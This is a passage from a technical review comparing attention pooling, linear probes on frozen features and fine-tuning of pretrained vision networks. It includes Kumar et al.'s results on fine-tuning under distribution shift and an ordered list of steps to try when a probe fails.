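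The gain was smaller on photographs, where the task was to name the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and lower of two animals. Attention guided by the question got both colours right in 17% of pairs, compared with about 4% for features pooled without the question and 33% for features from the correct region. Pooling was only part of the problem, because even features from the correct region often failed to give the answer.

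Shkolnikov's results on pose suggest that attention pooling is worth trying when images include a lot of background. For the direction a head faces, it raised average R² from 0.53 to 0.89 for DINOv2, from 0.61 to 0.84 for DINOv3 and from 0.46 to 0.79 for SigLIP 2. For the rotation of household objects, it gave no improvement and sometimes lowered R² by up to 0.06. The head pictures are loosely framed, while the object pictures are tightly cropped, so averaging over the whole object picture mixes in little irrelevant information. Early stopping on the test set probably inflates the attention scores somewhat.

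Shkolnikov also tested whether information about head pose is concentrated in a few patches. Removing the 100 patches with the largest feature vectors lowered DINOv3's R² by 0.126 for heads and 0.003 for objects, but removing 100 random patches lowered it by almost as much for heads (0.107). The framing explanation is plausible, but this test adds little support for it.

Attention pooling also works on convolutional networks. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) lists SimPool, which replaces average pooling in both convolutional networks and transformers. A simpler option for a ResNet-50 is to divide the final 7 by 7 grid into a few regions and average each one, which keeps the rough layout of the image. With attention pooling, the weights depend on the image, so the probe is no longer linear and needs its own untrained baseline.

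### Frozen features against fine-tuning

When the test pictures resemble the training pictures, fine-tuning usually performs better than a linear probe on frozen features. Zhai and colleagues found that their supervised ResNet-50 averaged 65.6% on VTAB with fine-tuning and 57.3% with a linear probe, using 1,000 examples per task. Kornblith and colleagues compared the two methods for 16 networks on 12 datasets, and fine-tuning did better in 179 of the 192 cases. Averaged over networks, it was significantly better on every dataset except Caltech-101. The gain was generally larger on larger datasets, but it was also substantial on the smallest, the flowers dataset.

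A linear probe can beat fine-tuning when the training set is very small. Evci and colleagues tested both on a scene task with 397 classes and only 1,000 training pictures, or two to three per class. Fine-tuning reached 16.6%, while a linear probe on the penultimate layer reached 34.4%. The probe also did clearly better on textures and pets.

The two methods can rank networks differently too. Zhai and colleagues pretrained some networks with only 10% of ImageNet's labels plus a self-supervised objective. These networks scored one to two points below the fully supervised network after fine-tuning, but four to five points below it with linear probes. They conclude that such networks have useful features that are not linearly separable. A linear probe can therefore be a poor way to choose a network for fine-tuning.

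### When fine-tuning does worse

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that the advantage of fine-tuning over a linear probe often reverses when the test pictures come from a different source than the training pictures. They also tried fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

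| Training pictures | Test pictures | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, similar classes from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
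| *Average of six datasets* | *Same source* | *85.1* | *82.9* | *85.7* |
| *Average of ten tests* | *Different source* | *59.3* | *66.2* | *68.9* |

The linear probe was better in eight of the ten tests that used data from a different source. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to reproduce the original datasets as closely as possible.

Kumar and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified linear network. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and a pretrained feature already computes this as $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The network multiplies this feature by a new weight $v$, which starts at 0. In every training picture, $x_2$ is 0.

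A linear probe learns $v = 1$ and is then correct on all pictures, including those where $x_2$ is not 0. Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $v b_1 = 1$, but $b_2$ stays fixed because $x_2$ is always 0 during training. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at about $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. The network is still correct on the training pictures, but it computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$ for a new picture because fine-tuning has distorted a feature that was perfect. If $v$ starts at the probe's value of 1, there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact, which is why fitting a probe first helps.

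Real networks behaved as this account predicts. In a test with 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of pictures from the familiar source only slightly farther than those from the new source (an average distance of 0.0188 against 0.0167). Fitting a probe before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001. Fine-tuning was still less accurate than the probe (61.3% against 67.1%) when the researchers used the new pictures to decide when to stop training, so overfitting is not the main cause of the gap.

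The result may not fully apply to supervised ImageNet networks, because the experiments used self-supervised and image-text networks and the theory assumes that the pretrained features are already good. When Kumar and colleagues used MoCo-v1, an older self-supervised network with weaker features, fine-tuning could do better on the new source as well. Supervised features represent some properties poorly, such as camera elevation, and for these the pretrained features may contain little worth preserving.

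Later work suggests that the last layer of a frozen network is not always the best one to use for unfamiliar pictures. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes on normal CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on versions with noise, blur or snow. As the corruption got stronger, the best layer came earlier in the network and its accuracy advantage over the last layer grew. This is harder to use in practice, because one has to choose the layer without seeing the new pictures. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) criticises earlier work for choosing layers with labelled examples from the new source, which people often lack, and combines several layers instead.

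### What to try, in order

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The first three keep the same frozen network, so success at any of them shows that its features capture the property. Each step should use validation images to choose among options, and the untrained baseline should get the same search, since trying 20 layers gives 20 chances of a lucky score.

1. Probe other layers, and combine several if no single one is enough. Head2Toe raised the average on VTAB from 57.0% to 65.8% this way, with most of the gain on digits, positions, angles and counts. Early layers are the best candidates for colour and texture.

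2. Change the pooling if the property belongs to a small part of the picture. Attention pooling raised DINOv2's R² on head pose from 0.53 to 0.89. It is unlikely to help if the object already fills the picture.

3. Fit a small nonlinear probe. Uselis and colleagues found that two hidden layers raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 80% to 92% for a DINO ResNet-50, though only from 79% to 82% for a supervised one. This step comes after pooling because Michalkiewicz and colleagues already used a probe with a hidden layer, and it still failed on averaged features. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) reports a similar failure on sound recordings, where attention pooling did better.

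4. Try another pretrained network. On finger joints, two networks trained only on ImageNet-1k labels reached an R² of 0.38 and 0.41, while the best five encoders reached about 0.55. A success here says nothing new about the first network.

5. Fine-tune, starting from the fitted probe. Fine-tuning raised the VTAB average from 57.3% to 65.6%, and starting from a probe gave Kumar and colleagues the best average on both familiar and unfamiliar sources. If the network will have to handle a new kind of picture, it is worth keeping the frozen probe and comparing the two on a few labelled examples of that kind.
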